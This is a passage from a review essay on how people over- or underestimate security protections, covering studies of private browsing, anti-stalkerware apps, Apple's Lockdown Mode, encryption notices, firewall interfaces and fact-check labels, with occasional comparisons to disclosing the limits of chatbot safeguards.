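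The interviewees averaged 3.21 out of 7 on a quiz about private browsing, and 6.31 on the same questions after a 15-minute tutorial. This shows that their beliefs could change, though people are likely to do well when they retake a quiz straight after a lesson, and nobody checked whether the interviewees browsed differently a month later. Once they understood the limits of private browsing, they criticised the existing explanations of it in some detail. According to an early version of the study, 17 of the 25 wanted a plain statement of whom the mode protects against to come before technical details such as what happens to cookies.

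A developer can therefore publish a safeguard's limits without informing many of its users. A help page about a chatbot's classifiers is more like the text in a private browsing window than a 15-minute lesson, and most users probably won't open it.

### Apps that search a phone for spyware

Users have trouble finding the limits of security software because they can see that a program is installed, but not how well it works or whether it is up to date. A 2007 study of American consumers by the antivirus company McAfee and the National Cyber Security Alliance compared what people said about their computers with what was on them. According to Virus Bulletin's *US users overestimating PC security* (2007), 87% believed they had antivirus software and 94% did, but only just over half had updated it in the past month. While 73% said they had a firewall, the researchers found one on 81% of machines,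 but it was switched on in only 64%. These users had the tools but wrongly assumed they were working properly. McAfee had an interest in the result, but the researchers did inspect the machines.

*Comparing User Perceptions of Anti-Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality* (Fassl, Anell and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison in more depth. Stalkerware is spyware that people install on someone else's phone, often a partner's, to monitor that person's messages and location. The researchers analysed 518 reviews of two Android apps that claim to detect it, Lookout Mobile Security and the much smaller Anti Spy Mobile PRO. They then reverse-engineered both apps to find out how they worked.

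Reviewers judged the apps by what they could see, such as the design, the alerts and whether anything had gone wrong. Two reviewers of the same app interpreted a lack of visible results differently. One wrote that it had found nothing yet, "but thats a good thing!!", and felt much safer. The other could not tell that it did anything and called it a rip-off. Neither had much evidence, because a phone with stalkerware that the app misses looks the same to its owner as a phone without stalkerware.

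Anti Spy Mobile PRO relies heavily on a built-in list of 494 known spyware apps. It compares the list with the package name of each app on the phone, a label that Android uses to identify the app and that a stalkerware maker can easily change. If an app isn't on the list, Anti Spy Mobile checks its permissions, such as reading text messages or using the microphone, and may label it "suspicious". The researchers installed two well-known spyware apps, mSpy and SpyFone, and found that neither was on the list. Anti Spy Mobile labeled both "suspicious", but it gave the same label to Signal, an ordinary messaging app.

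The app's daily notification leaves out suspicious apps. A woman whose former partner had put mSpy on her phone could therefore get a reassuring message every day. She would find mSpy only if she opened the app and looked through its warnings, where it has the same label as harmless programs. She might well feel safe enough to text someone about her plans to move house.

Fassl and colleagues found that Lookout did better, correctly identifying all three spyware apps they tried. It also displayed a permanent notification that "everything is OK". Such messages can reassure people whether or not the detection works, and the researchers note that developers could misuse this. The two apps also differed in what they classified as spyware. Lookout classified Find My Kids, an app for tracking children, as safe, while Anti Spy Mobile listed it as spyware. A worried parent or a controlling partner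 could use an app like this, so users can't tell what "OK" means unless they know which apps the developer counts as spyware.

CyberInsider's *Android's default security tool fails to detect most stalkerware apps* reports on a 2025 test in which the laboratory AV-Comparatives tried security products on 17 stalkerware apps. Detection was better overall than in similar tests in 2020 and 2021, though two products caught only 59% and 65% of the apps. The testers also found that many alerts still used generic labels that might leave victims unsure what threat they faced or how to respond safely.

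The two Android apps are closer than private browsing to a safeguard with an undisclosed limit, since the researchers had to decompile them to learn what they could detect. Even so, the reviews don't establish that non-disclosure causes overtrust. People who write reviews are often unusually pleased or angry, and nobody knows what was on their phones, so the reviewer who felt safer may have had a clean phone and been right. The reviews also don't show how people would have felt if the app had told them about the 494 names. Fassl and colleagues warn that a gap between what people expect of an app and what it can do can lead them to take more risks, but the reviews mostly record feelings about the apps, not what people did afterward.

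### Padlocks and privacy policies

For years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. The padlock meant that outsiders could not read or alter what passed between the user and the site. A fraudster could set up an encrypted connection as easily as a bank could, but many people took the padlock as a sign that a site was trustworthy. Google gave this misunderstanding as a reason for replacing Chrome's padlock with a neutral settings icon in 2023, noting that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used encryption and so displayed the padlock too.

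People can also mistake a document for a protection. In national surveys between 2003 and 2015, the communications scholar Joseph Turow and colleagues repeatedly found that many Americans believed a website with a privacy policy would not share their information without permission. The respondents took the existence of a policy as a promise, though the policy itself may state that the company shares a great deal. Users could make the same mistake about an AI company's long safety report, especially if they hear that it exists and never open it.

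The facts were public in both cases, as they were with private browsing, but they were hidden or hard to find for passwords and anti-stalkerware apps. People thus overestimate protections whether or not the limits are public. Hidden limits might make the errors larger or more common, but none of these studies tests this by comparing the same tool with and without disclosure. Comparing private browsing with a spyware scanner can't settle the question, because the tools differ in too many other ways.

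Abu-Salma and Livshits's interviewees called the phrase "browse privately" misleading. When the researchers asked for better names for private browsing mode, suggestions in the early version of the study included "everything but private" and "useless".

### People who expect too little

Some people make the opposite mistake and dismiss protections that work. *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* cites earlier research on secure messaging by Abu-Salma and others, in which most users thought encrypting their communications was futile. Someone who believes this has little reason to choose an encrypted messaging app over an ordinary one and, like someone who thinks every app is secure, may send a bank password or medical result by whichever is more convenient.

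People can also avoid a protection because they worry about how using it will make them look. One man in the private browsing study had stopped using private browsing partly because he associated it with people who were "up to no good" and did not want others to see him as a cybercriminal. He also thought it was useless, since he could clear his browsing history by hand. Other researchers had already found that people saw routine use of encryption as paranoid.

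Stating a tool's limits plainly could help the man who opened malicious pages in a private window because he thought it protected him. But a list of encryption's weaknesses might only strengthen the belief of someone who already considers it futile, so a developer would also have to explain what encryption does protect.

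## A three-month study of Apple's Lockdown Mode

Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced for iPhones in September 2022, is an optional hardening setting that disables features to leave attackers fewer ways in. It is unrelated to the ChatGPT setting of the same name. In disclosure, it falls between private browsing, whose limits are public, and the anti-stalkerware apps, whose limits are hidden. Apple publishes a list of what the mode switches off but says little about the attacks behind each restriction. A year after the release, a computer science student used the mode for three months and kept a journal, which became the basis of a study about what Apple had left unsaid.

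### What the mode switches off

Apple aims the mode at "the very few individuals" whom attackers might single out because of who they are or what they do. Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* identifies the threat as mercenary spyware, which private companies develop and sell, mostly to governments, for breaking into particular people's phones. Its targets live all over the world. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) cites a report that Apple had warned customers in 110 countries of suspected attacks. Apple sent another round of warnings to customers in 99 countries that autumn, according to Smalley's *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (2026). One recipient, the journalist Ragıp Soylu, had already received two warnings that year.

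Some of this spyware can infect a phone without its owner tapping anything, which security researchers call a zero-click attack. For example, a phone that receives a link may automatically fetch a preview of the page. If the preview software has a flaw, an attacker can use it to run code on the phone. Lockdown Mode turns previews off, which blocks this attack even if Apple doesn't know about the flaw.

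Many of the other restrictions follow the same logic. In Apple's Messages app, the mode disables links and blocks most attachments other than certain images, videos and audio. It also blocks FaceTime calls from anyone the user has not called in the past 30 days, and invitations to Apple services from people the user has never invited. It turns off some complex web technologies in Safari, so pages may load slowly or without images. The phone stops using 2G networks, no longer joins insecure Wi-Fi automatically, and must be unlocked before it will connect to a computer. The mode also removes the location from photos the user shares.

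### One student and 415 journal entries

*I Blame Apple in Part for My False Expectations* (Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues, 2024) describes itself as the first academic study of Lockdown Mode. It used autoethnography, a method in which researchers record and analyse their own experience. Studying people who may be under government surveillance can endanger both them and the researchers, and a laboratory session would miss much of people's everyday phone use. The only participant was therefore the first author, Benedikt Mader, a 23-year-old graduate student in Germany who cared about privacy but was an unlikely target for spyware. He had not used an iPhone since 2018 and had never heard of Lockdown Mode.

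In June 2023 he practised keeping the journal on his Android phone. He spent July on an iPhone with Lockdown Mode off, to learn how it normally behaved. He then used it in Lockdown Mode for 92 days from August to October, apart from a week when its screen needed replacing. Each evening he answered six questions about each thing he had done on the phone, including where he was, who was involved and whether anything had gone wrong. He wrote 415 entries, 203 of them while using Lockdown Mode, and took 127 screenshots. He also listed features that the mode might affect and deliberately tried the ones he didn't come across.

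The whole team met every week to discuss what he had noticed. At the end of the year he recorded 56 spoken reflections on the journal, and a co-author interviewed him about a first draft of his account.

### Restrictions that Apple does not list

Apple's list of restrictions was incomplete. Lockdown Mode blocked a friend's iPhone from sharing the friend's name and profile picture with Mader, and it stopped other people from sending him their destination in Apple Maps. Neither restriction was in the documentation he had read, and Apple's current list still omits both. Martin Shelton, a security trainer at the Freedom of the Press Foundation who uses the mode every day, has also received alerts that it blocked a location-sharing request from someone he knows.

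Shelton also reports that Lockdown Mode sometimes blocks text messages to or from unfamiliar numbers, whereas Apple states that plain text messages continue to work. Apple's statement may be too broad, or another feature may be blocking the messages. Without fuller documentation, even a professional trainer would find it hard to tell which.

Mader blamed Lockdown Mode for faults it had not caused. Once, when he tried to buy a public transport ticket, the payment failed with a vague error message. He suspected the mode, but the payment worked a few days later, and he learned that people without iPhones had seen the same error. He was expecting trouble because most apps had displayed a notice when he first opened them that the mode might limit them. A user with more at stake might have turned the mode off to buy the ticket, which would have removed its protection without fixing the payment.

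Mader also found no explanation from Apple of who the attackers were, what they could do or how each restriction would hinder them. The current support page names mercenary spyware, but it ties only the restriction on configuration profiles to a particular attack. An attacker could try to install these files to change a phone's settings. Mader summed up Apple's attitude as "trust me bro". He and his co-authors compared it to the need-to-know principle that Adams and Sasse had criticised in company security departments.

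This vagueness can discourage people who need the mode from using it. A reader asked the Freedom of the Press Foundation whether its trainers still recommended Lockdown Mode, since Apple made it sound useful only to "a very rare group of people". But Shelton took Apple's wording as a warning to journalists that their work might make them targets, and strongly recommended trying the mode.

### Attacks on the phone and disclosures by its owner

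Mader was most puzzled that the mode stopped him from receiving a friend's name and picture but let him send his own, which the phone shared with his contacts by default. He thought Apple had it backwards. He wrote in his journal that receiving a name and picture seemed harmless, whereas somebody who had given a few contacts an alias might accidentally send them a real name and photo.

| Situation | What happened in Lockdown Mode in 2023 | Does Apple's current page mention it? |
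|---|---|---|
| Someone sends a PDF in Messages | The phone blocks it | Yes, under attachments |
| Someone sends a PDF in another company's messaging app, such as Signal | The user can open it | No |
| A contact shares their name and picture | The phone blocks them | No |
| The user shares their own name and picture | The phone sends them | No |
| A contact shares a destination in Apple Maps | The phone blocks it | No |
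| The user shares their own destination | The phone sends it | No |

The team worked out a likely explanation. A phone has to process whatever arrives from outside, and a flaw in the software that does this can let an attacker in. Sending out the owner's name creates no such opening, though it may reveal the owner's identity to the wrong person. Lockdown Mode therefore resists technical attacks but does little about information that users give away by accident or because someone tricked them. Apple's description did not make this distinction, and Mader understood it only after talking to his co-authors.

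The team had more trouble explaining why the mode left other companies' messaging apps alone. At first they supposed that Apple had focused on its own apps because those had known weaknesses. Later they decided the reason was probably that Apple's apps have privileged access to the system. Signal lacks that access, so attackers have less to gain by breaking into it. That would make the design sensible, but the team, who all worked at a university on closely related subjects, describe their search for reasons as slow and full of guesswork. An activist who switches to Signal because Messages keeps blocking files has even less chance of knowing whether the mode still offers any protection there.

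Another of Mader's expectations comes close to a false sense of security. One of his conversations had switched from iMessage to ordinary SMS some time before he noticed. Apple encrypts iMessages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, but SMS has no such protection. "Lockdown should prevent such mistakes," he wrote. He had assumed that a mode for people under surveillance would keep their messages private, and for a while his messages were less private than he thought. But the phone had not clearly warned him of the switch, so he might have carried on the same way without Lockdown Mode.

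### Too many notices and too little sign of protection

The mode's notifications could be very annoying. After Mader joined his family's iCloud group, his phone showed him a message three times in six days that it would not share his Screen Time data with them, and he found no way to turn the message off. With iOS 17, each time someone called or wrote, he could get a notice that the phone had blocked that person's name and picture. He also often saw a warning about insecure Wi-Fi, and thought people would simply click through it.

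Other restrictions got in his way. Before a hike, a friend sent him a web page with the route, and Lockdown Mode removed the map. He could have exempted the site, but the phone warned that this might increase his risk from "a highly sophisticated cyberattack", so he kept the mode on and let his friend navigate. He couldn't exempt blocked files in Messages. The phone showed a blank icon without the file's name, and the only remedy it offered was to turn off Lockdown Mode altogether. Mader doubted that people who had to do this regularly would keep turning it back on.

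Yet for most of the three months he hardly noticed the mode. "Could as well not be active," he wrote on 5 August, less than a week after turning it on. The notices had led him to expect serious disruption, hence the complaint in the paper's title, and when little changed he became unsure whether anything was protecting him. The lack of disruption might have reassured someone else, just as the reviewer of the anti-spyware app was reassured when it found nothing. Shelton notices no meaningful difference on a laptop in Lockdown Mode and tells journalists they may appreciate the "peace of mind".

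The annoyance and the unease both arise because users see the mode's drawbacks but hardly ever its benefit. A phone can show a notice that it has blocked a friend's profile picture, but it usually can't report an attack that never started. Mader and colleagues suggest that the phone should show each kind of notice once, with occasional reminders, and display a small, permanent sign that the mode is on, like the label already in Safari.

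A sign like that would calm the user without explaining what the mode covers. In an experiment the team cite, people using a voting system felt reassured when the screen mentioned encryption, though that doesn't mean they knew what encryption does. The sign could also be false, since Jamf Threat Labs, a security research group, demonstrated that an attacker who had already broken into a phone could make Lockdown Mode look on when it was off. If Apple adopted the suggestion, it would need to state the mode's limits near the sign, or people like Mader might go from underestimating their protection to overestimating it.

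### What one journal can support

The team changed its claims between the 2024 preprint and the revised paper (2026). The preprint's abstract called Apple's approach harmful because, without detailed knowledge of the mode's boundaries, at-risk users "may be lulled into a false sense of security". The revised abstract omits this claim, and the phrase appears only once in the revised paper, in the discussion of how visible protection should be.

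The narrower version fits the evidence better. The journal is strong evidence that Apple's information was incomplete. One careful user is enough to show this, because if the phone blocks a shared destination and Apple's list doesn't include that restriction, the list has a gap. Whether the gap leads people to overtrust the mode is a separate question, which depends on the three links set out earlier: an inflated belief, a risk taken because of it, and missing disclosure as the cause.

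Mader expected Lockdown Mode to guard against accidental disclosure, which it doesn't. But he was also suspicious of it from the start, and more often felt that it was doing too little. Nobody in the study was at risk, so it can't show what a dissident or an investigative reporter would have assumed. Such people might know far more or far less about spyware than he did.

The journal contains almost nothing on risk-taking. Mader never reports that feeling safe in Lockdown Mode led him to open a file or tell anyone a secret. He had no dangerous work to do on the phone, so he had little opportunity to take such risks. When Lockdown Mode left him without his map, he accepted the inconvenience.

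One hint about the cause is that Mader's confusion about contact sharing cleared up once his co-authors suggested that the mode was meant for technical attacks. A sentence from Apple explaining this might have had the same effect in August. But this is one person's change of mind, after weeks of discussion with security researchers, and the study had no one to compare him with.

The restrictions have also changed since 2023. Mader used iOS 16 and the first releases of iOS 17, when Apple's published list did not include, for example, the 30-day rule for FaceTime. His account of what the mode blocked describes that period, but his complaint about contact and destination sharing still applies to the documentation.

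### Apple's record of attacks

Lockdown Mode seems to work well against mercenary spyware, the threat Apple built it for. In March 2026 an Apple spokesperson said the company knew of no successful attack of this kind on a device with the mode turned on (MacRumors, *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked*, 2026). Apple has an interest in saying so, but Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab, said he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of a successful attack either. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, has confirmed at least two cases in which the mode blocked an attack, one using Pegasus, the best-known mercenary spyware, and the other using a rival product called Predator.

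Google researchers also found spyware that stopped its attack if it detected Lockdown Mode, apparently to avoid leaving traces. This protects the user, but it means that the clean record partly reflects abandoned attacks. The record also wouldn't include an attack that succeeded and left no trace. There is some evidence that the mode also protects against people who have physical access to the phone. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, it prevented investigators from using forensic equipment on a *Washington Post* reporter's phone during a raid on her home in early 2026.

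None of this conflicts with Mader's complaints. A reporter who knows nothing about zero-click attacks can turn the mode on because a trainer recommended it and be much safer from Pegasus. She would still be exposed to threats the mode doesn't cover, such as a stranger who poses as a source and asks for her real name. Apple's good record on spyware could even make her less careful about those threats, if she assumed the mode protected her from them too.

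News coverage can encourage that sort of generalisation. Apple limited its statement to mercenary spyware and to what the company knew. MacRumors dropped both limits in its headline and claimed that nobody had ever hacked an iPhone in Lockdown Mode. Someone who read only the headline would overrate the mode, even though Apple had stated the limits.

In November 2026, a team of security researchers called Calif demonstrated a break-in to an iPhone in Lockdown Mode. Adorno (2026), in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, called this the first confirmation that the mode can be fooled, but noted that the phone's owner had to accept something first, so it was not a zero-click attack. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, points out that Apple's March statement was not wrong, because it referred to real spyware attacks. But Stefan Esser, a member of the Calif team, dismissed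 such statements as mainly marketing. He thinks the mode can only switch features off, tighten other defences, or make an attack that needs no tap require a single tap.

That last effect is very useful to a user who knows about it, because it gives them the chance to refuse. Someone who thinks Lockdown Mode makes every file safe to accept could waste that chance. Nobody has measured how many people believe this.

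### Where a photo was taken

A 2026 dispute over photo locations is a clearer case of people overrating the mode. Phones normally store a photo's location in the image file. Commenters on the Mac website The Eclectic Light Company claimed that Lockdown Mode stopped this "at source", so that new photos contained no location. Apple claims less on its settings screen: "Location will be excluded by default when sharing photos."

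The Eclectic Light Company's *How does Lockdown Mode affect location data?* describes a test of an iPhone 15 Pro in Lockdown Mode. Three photos taken with two camera apps all contained full location data. Lockdown Mode still allowed photos to be exported as unmodified originals, which kept the location data. Ordinary exports kept or removed it according to the user's settings.

The mistake could be serious at a border. Suppose a journalist photographs a source's house with the mode on, believing that the phone will not record where she was. If officials search her phone, they can read the address from the image even though she never shared it. She would have taken a risk because she overtrusted the mode, though the commenters described only what they believed.

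Non-disclosure explains little of this error, because the settings screen refers to sharing and the commenters assumed more than that. Apple could still be clearer. Its support page says that location information is excluded when users share photos, but it omits the words "by default" and doesn't mention unmodified originals or spell out that the camera keeps recording locations. The Eclectic Light Company advises anyone who must not leak a location to turn off the camera's access to location data, a separate setting that Lockdown Mode does not change.

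## Experiments on explained limits and partial protection

Experiments can test whether a clearer explanation of a protection's limits helps people, while surveys and diaries can show that people misjudge the protection but not whether a clearer explanation would have helped. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different explanations, so any later difference between the groups must come from the explanation or from chance. In some experiments, researchers kept the tool the same and varied how they described it. In others, they varied the protection itself, for example by putting warnings on only some false headlines, and examined how people treated what remained unprotected.

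### Thirteen explanations of private browsing

One of these experiments was the private browsing survey of 460 people mentioned earlier. In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) invented a browser called Onyx and gave each participant one of 13 descriptions of its private mode. Twelve came from real browsers, with the name changed. The researchers wrote the other as a control, and it offered only a vague assurance that the mode "protects your privacy and keeps you safe". Participants then answered questions about twenty situations in which a man called Brian used Onyx on a new computer. They could reopen the description at any time.

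Six of the situations had no single right answer, because the answer depended on the browser or the circumstances. On the other 14, people who had read the vague assurance got 10.4 right on average. Only two of the real texts led to significantly higher scores, Chrome's current desktop text (11.1) and the one it had just replaced (11.3). Both listed websites, employers and internet providers as parties that could still see what the user did. After adjustment for age, gender and other differences, readers of each text got about one more answer right than those who read the vague assurance. The p-values, 0.032 and 0.028, aren't corrected for the comparison of twelve texts with the control, so either result alone could easily be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain both, because the two texts had nearly the same message.

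The effect on some beliefs was much larger than these averages. Brave and Firefox each had a long desktop text that listed employers and internet providers as able to see the user's activity, and a short mobile text that didn't list anyone.

| Text | Names employers and internet providers? | Readers who thought the internet provider could not track Brian | Readers who thought his employer could not |
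|---|---|---|---|
| Brave, desktop | Yes | 5.4% | 13.5% |
| Brave, mobile | No | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Firefox, desktop | Yes | 5.9% | 17.1% |
| Firefox, mobile | No | 37.1% | 45.7% |

The error rate was about 60% to 85% lower among people whose text named the limit. Of the people who read the vague assurance, 40.5% thought the employer could not track Brian, three times the rate for Brave's desktop text. The percentages are imprecise because each text had only about 35 readers, and the long texts differed from the short ones in other ways. But the pattern held in both browsers and is some of the best evidence that leaving out a limit can sustain a false belief.

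Readers also inferred a little more from a stated limit than the text said. Neither Firefox text mentioned governments, yet only 8.6% of those who read the desktop version thought the government could not track Brian, compared with 42.9% of those who read the mobile version. Someone who learns that an internet provider can see everything may work out that the police could ask the provider for it.

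Other false beliefs persisted whichever text participants read. Across all 13 groups, 40.2% thought websites could not estimate Brian's location in private mode, and 27.1% thought the mode gave better protection against viruses, subjects that none of the texts mentioned. The most common overestimate, held by 56.3%, was that Google would not save the searches of someone logged in to a Google account. Several texts included a warning that websites could see what the user did there, but it made no significant difference to this belief. Readers apparently didn't connect "websites that you visit" with their own Google account.

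One woman had tested this belief at home by searching for something in private mode. The browser did not suggest it when she later began typing, so she concluded that Google had not kept the search. Her test could only check her own device. Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary users need the explanation because they can't run the experiments that would reveal online tracking.

Stating limits also led some readers to underestimate the protection. Private mode keeps a downloaded file, but in most browsers it removes the file's name from the list of recent downloads. Firefox's desktop text mentioned that downloads would be saved, and 77.1% of its readers expected the name to stay on the list too, compared with 32.4% of those who read only the vague assurance. Readers of the Chrome, Brave and Edge desktop texts were also worse than the control group at predicting that Brian would see fewer targeted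 advertisements.

All participants were told to read the text carefully, so this experiment is close to a best case for a written explanation. They were Americans recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They described what would happen to Brian, but the researchers did not record what they later did in their own browsers. Every group read some text, so the researchers could compare a stated limit with a general reassurance, but not with no text at all.

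### A firewall whose setting covered one kind of network

The limits of private browsing were public, even when a particular text left them out. The personal firewall in Windows Vista is a closer example of an undisclosed limit, because its main screen didn't clearly show users where the protection stopped. A firewall blocks unwanted connections to a computer. Vista kept separate firewall settings for public places such as coffee shops, private networks at home or work, and networks run by an administrator, and switched between them automatically when a laptop moved.

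In the basic interface, changing a setting affected only the current type of location. Suppose a man in a café notices that his firewall is off and turns it on, which turns it on only for public networks. If it is also off for private networks, it will be off when he connects at a friend's flat and labels that network private, and he will have no reason to check because he remembers turning it on.

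*Revealing Hidden Context* (Raja, 2009) describes a laboratory study in which 60 people used the Vista firewall interface and a prototype that showed the network location along with the firewall's settings. The experimenter first explained that a laptop can connect from public and private places and had each participant set the location, so everyone knew that locations existed. Half of the participants carried out tasks with the Vista interface first, and the other half started with the prototype. After each interface, the researchers assessed how well participants understood the firewall and whether they could tell when it was on.

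| Order of use | Complete understanding at the start | After the first interface | After the second interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista, then prototype | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Prototype, then Vista | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

After using Vista's interface, many participants thought the firewall was on in a location where it was off, or off where it was on. Raja classed both errors as dangerous misconceptions, though only the first is a false sense of security. After using the prototype, participants described the settings correctly every time.

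The tool was the same in both conditions and only the screen differed, so the hidden boundary, or at least the way the screen hid it, was a cause of the false beliefs. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing the third link in the claim about overtrust, that the missing disclosure produced the belief.

The second row of the table is more discouraging. Of the 30 people who began with the prototype, 23 understood the firewall fully, but only six did after using the interface that hid the location. They may have forgotten what they had learned once it left the screen, or reasonably assumed that the Vista firewall worked differently from the prototype. Either way, explaining the boundary once didn't protect them when they moved to a screen that left it out. Raja concluded that education could help but that a training video would not be enough.

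The study measured only participants' beliefs. They followed an experimenter's instructions on a borrowed laptop and answered questions immediately, so the study can't show how many would have relied on a firewall that was off. Later work in Raja's thesis, *Towards improving the usability of personal firewalls* (2011), gives a hint about behaviour. Most interviewees didn't know what a firewall did and encountered theirs only when it prompted them to allow or block a connection. Raja then designed warnings that pictured the firewall as a physical barrier. In a laboratory comparison, these made people more likely to choose the safe option than warnings based on a popular product did. However, they explained an immediate danger, which is easier to act on than a limit that may matter later.

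### Announcing protection without stating its limits

Many products tell users only that a protection exists. *On the Limited Impact of Visualizing Encryption* (Stransky, Wermke and colleagues, 2021) used five online studies with 683 people to measure how such announcements affect trust. The protection was end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone except the sender and the recipient from reading a message but usually doesn't hide who is writing to whom, or when. None of the announcements mentioned that limit.

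The researchers wanted to raise trust in encryption, because people often expect too little of it. In their first study, 80 of 149 Americans used an app that encrypts messages end to end by default, but 50 of those 80 preferred something less secure, such as email or text messages, for confidential conversations; one participant felt that a text message was "off the grid".

In the second study, 196 WhatsApp users watched a video of a supposed update to the app. Before the conversation began, some saw one of six short sentences about the app's security, and others saw a blank screen. They then rated the app's trustworthiness, security and privacy, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from −2 to +2. The sentence "Messages to this chat are now encrypted" raised the score by 0.68 points over the blank screen. The other five sentences made no reliable difference, including one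 with the more exact phrase "end-to-end encrypted", which came out at −0.09.

In the third study, with 86 people, adding a picture of a shield to the sentence lowered the score by 0.70 points. Pictures of a lock and an envelope also seemed to lower it, but this was less certain. In the fourth study, with 107 people, animations of the encryption process had no clear effect beyond that of the sentence. The last study used a different recruitment site and an invented app, partly to remove the influence of WhatsApp's reputation. In that study, the sentence about encryption raised the score by 0.45 points compared with not mentioning encryption.

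Most groups had fewer than 30 people, so any one of these results could be due to chance, but the sentence helped in two separate studies. It was easy to add and viewers had no way to check it, so a false announcement would presumably have reassured them just as well. When the last group explained how they judge an app's security, 33% mentioned the provider's reputation, and 29% said they would not know how to recognise encryption.

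These scores measure how safe people felt, so a higher score is an improvement only for people who had underestimated their protection. A sentence that rightly reassures a nervous user about sending a medical result through an encrypted app could also lead a journalist to believe, wrongly, that nobody can find out which sources she contacts.

Adding the limit to the sentence might not help much in daily use. Stransky and colleagues cite an experiment in which Akgul and colleagues put explanations of encryption inside a messaging app, where people would see them while writing to someone. Participants noticed the explanations but paid them little attention, which limited how much they learned. Participants in the private browsing experiment had nothing to do but read.

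### Headlines that carry no warning

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began putting the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on some false news stories. People can invent stories far faster than fact-checkers can check them, so most false headlines were bound to go unlabelled. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied how readers interpret these unlabelled headlines. A missing label could mean that nobody had checked the headline or that it had passed a check. If readers assume it passed, labelling some stories will make the unlabelled ones more believable, which is the implied truth effect mentioned earlier.

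The inference follows from Bayes' theorem, much like the earlier calculation about unblocked chatbot answers. Let *p* be the reader's initial belief that a headline is true, and *q* the chance that fact-checkers have examined it. In the simplest version, the fact-checkers never make mistakes and label only the false headlines they find. Then

P(true | no label) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

This is greater than *p* whenever there is any chance of a check. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.75, a missing label raises the reader's belief to 0.8. Now suppose the fact-checkers also put a "true" label on every headline that passes. A headline without a label must then be one they haven't examined, whether it is true or false, and the formula becomes

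P(true | no label) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = p

The missing label no longer carries any information, so the effect should disappear. Pennycook and colleagues made the same two predictions with a fuller model in which fact-checkers sometimes make mistakes.

Their first study, with 5,271 people from Mechanical Turk, tested only the first prediction. Everyone rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines. For about half of the participants, six of the false headlines carried Facebook's label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Ratings of false headlines without a label rose from 0.220 to 0.229, and ratings of true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. These increases were statistically clear because the study was large, but they were only about one hundredth of the scale, which hardly anyone would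 notice.

The second study used a much more obvious signal, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants, who all had social media accounts and were willing to share political content, said whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw no stamps. Another saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines. A third group saw those stamps and also "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. The table gives the share of headlines that people would consider sharing.

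| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | | | 46.0% |

When the only stamps used were "FALSE", people became more willing to share false headlines without a stamp. When some headlines were also stamped "TRUE", this effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% thought the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, compared with 16.0% in the group that saw both stamps.

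The instructions had told all participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and had told the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps that a headline without one was either unchecked or true. This general statement of coverage didn't stop the inference, but showing which headlines had passed did. A chatbot's developer might provide a similar general statement by publishing a list of subjects the chatbot's classifiers cover. To provide the equivalent of the "TRUE" stamps, the chatbot would have to show on each answer whether a check had applied to it.

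The inference was also partly justified. Of the 20 unstamped headlines that each person in the second group saw, 16 were true, compared with 16 of 32 in the group without stamps. An unstamped headline was therefore more likely to be true, and a sensible reader who knew how the stamps worked should have trusted it more. In the first study too, two-thirds of the unlabeled headlines were true, up from one-half, and people's ratings barely moved. They had no way of knowing that proportion, and a rating isn't a probability, but it is hard to call this overtrust on average. The harm comes from the particular false headlines that are left unmarked.

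Whether labels do good overall depends on what share of false headlines get one. The unwanted effect was about a third as large as the intended one, so Pennycook and colleagues estimate that labels would increase average belief in false news if they reached fewer than about a third of false headlines. The estimate assumes that the unwanted effect stays the same size when labels are rare. It probably shrinks, because readers who see few labels have less reason to think anyone has checked the rest.

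The "TRUE" stamps had their own drawback, which was that people's willingness to share unstamped true headlines fell from 40.9% to 35.2%. A developer who marks some answers as checked might likewise make users wary of reliable answers on subjects the check didn't cover, which would be undertrust.

Not every study has found the implied truth effect. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton and colleagues (2019) tested "Disputed" and "Rated false" labels in a preregistered experiment. The labels reduced belief in the headlines that carried them but didn't change how accurate people found the unlabelled ones. An effect as small as the one in Pennycook and colleagues' first study would be easy to miss in a smaller experiment, so the two results may not conflict. Pennycook and colleagues found a larger effect in their second study, which used bold stamps and a hypothetical question about sharing.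 It would be useful to know whether that effect holds on a real social network, where people scroll past most headlines in a second or two.

### Control, small payments and phishing lessons

Sharing a headline carries little risk for the reader. Other experiments have examined whether feeling protected leads people to expose themselves to harm. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein (2013) tested whether people reveal more personal information when they feel in control of it.

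In one of their three experiments, students answered personal questions for profiles on a new university website. Some were told that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a random half. The second group was less willing to answer, even though their chance of exposure was half as high. Random selection took away their control over publication, which seems to have worried them more than the lower risk reassured them. In another experiment, people who could decide whether to publish their answers revealed more, although strangers would be no less able to read and use what they released.

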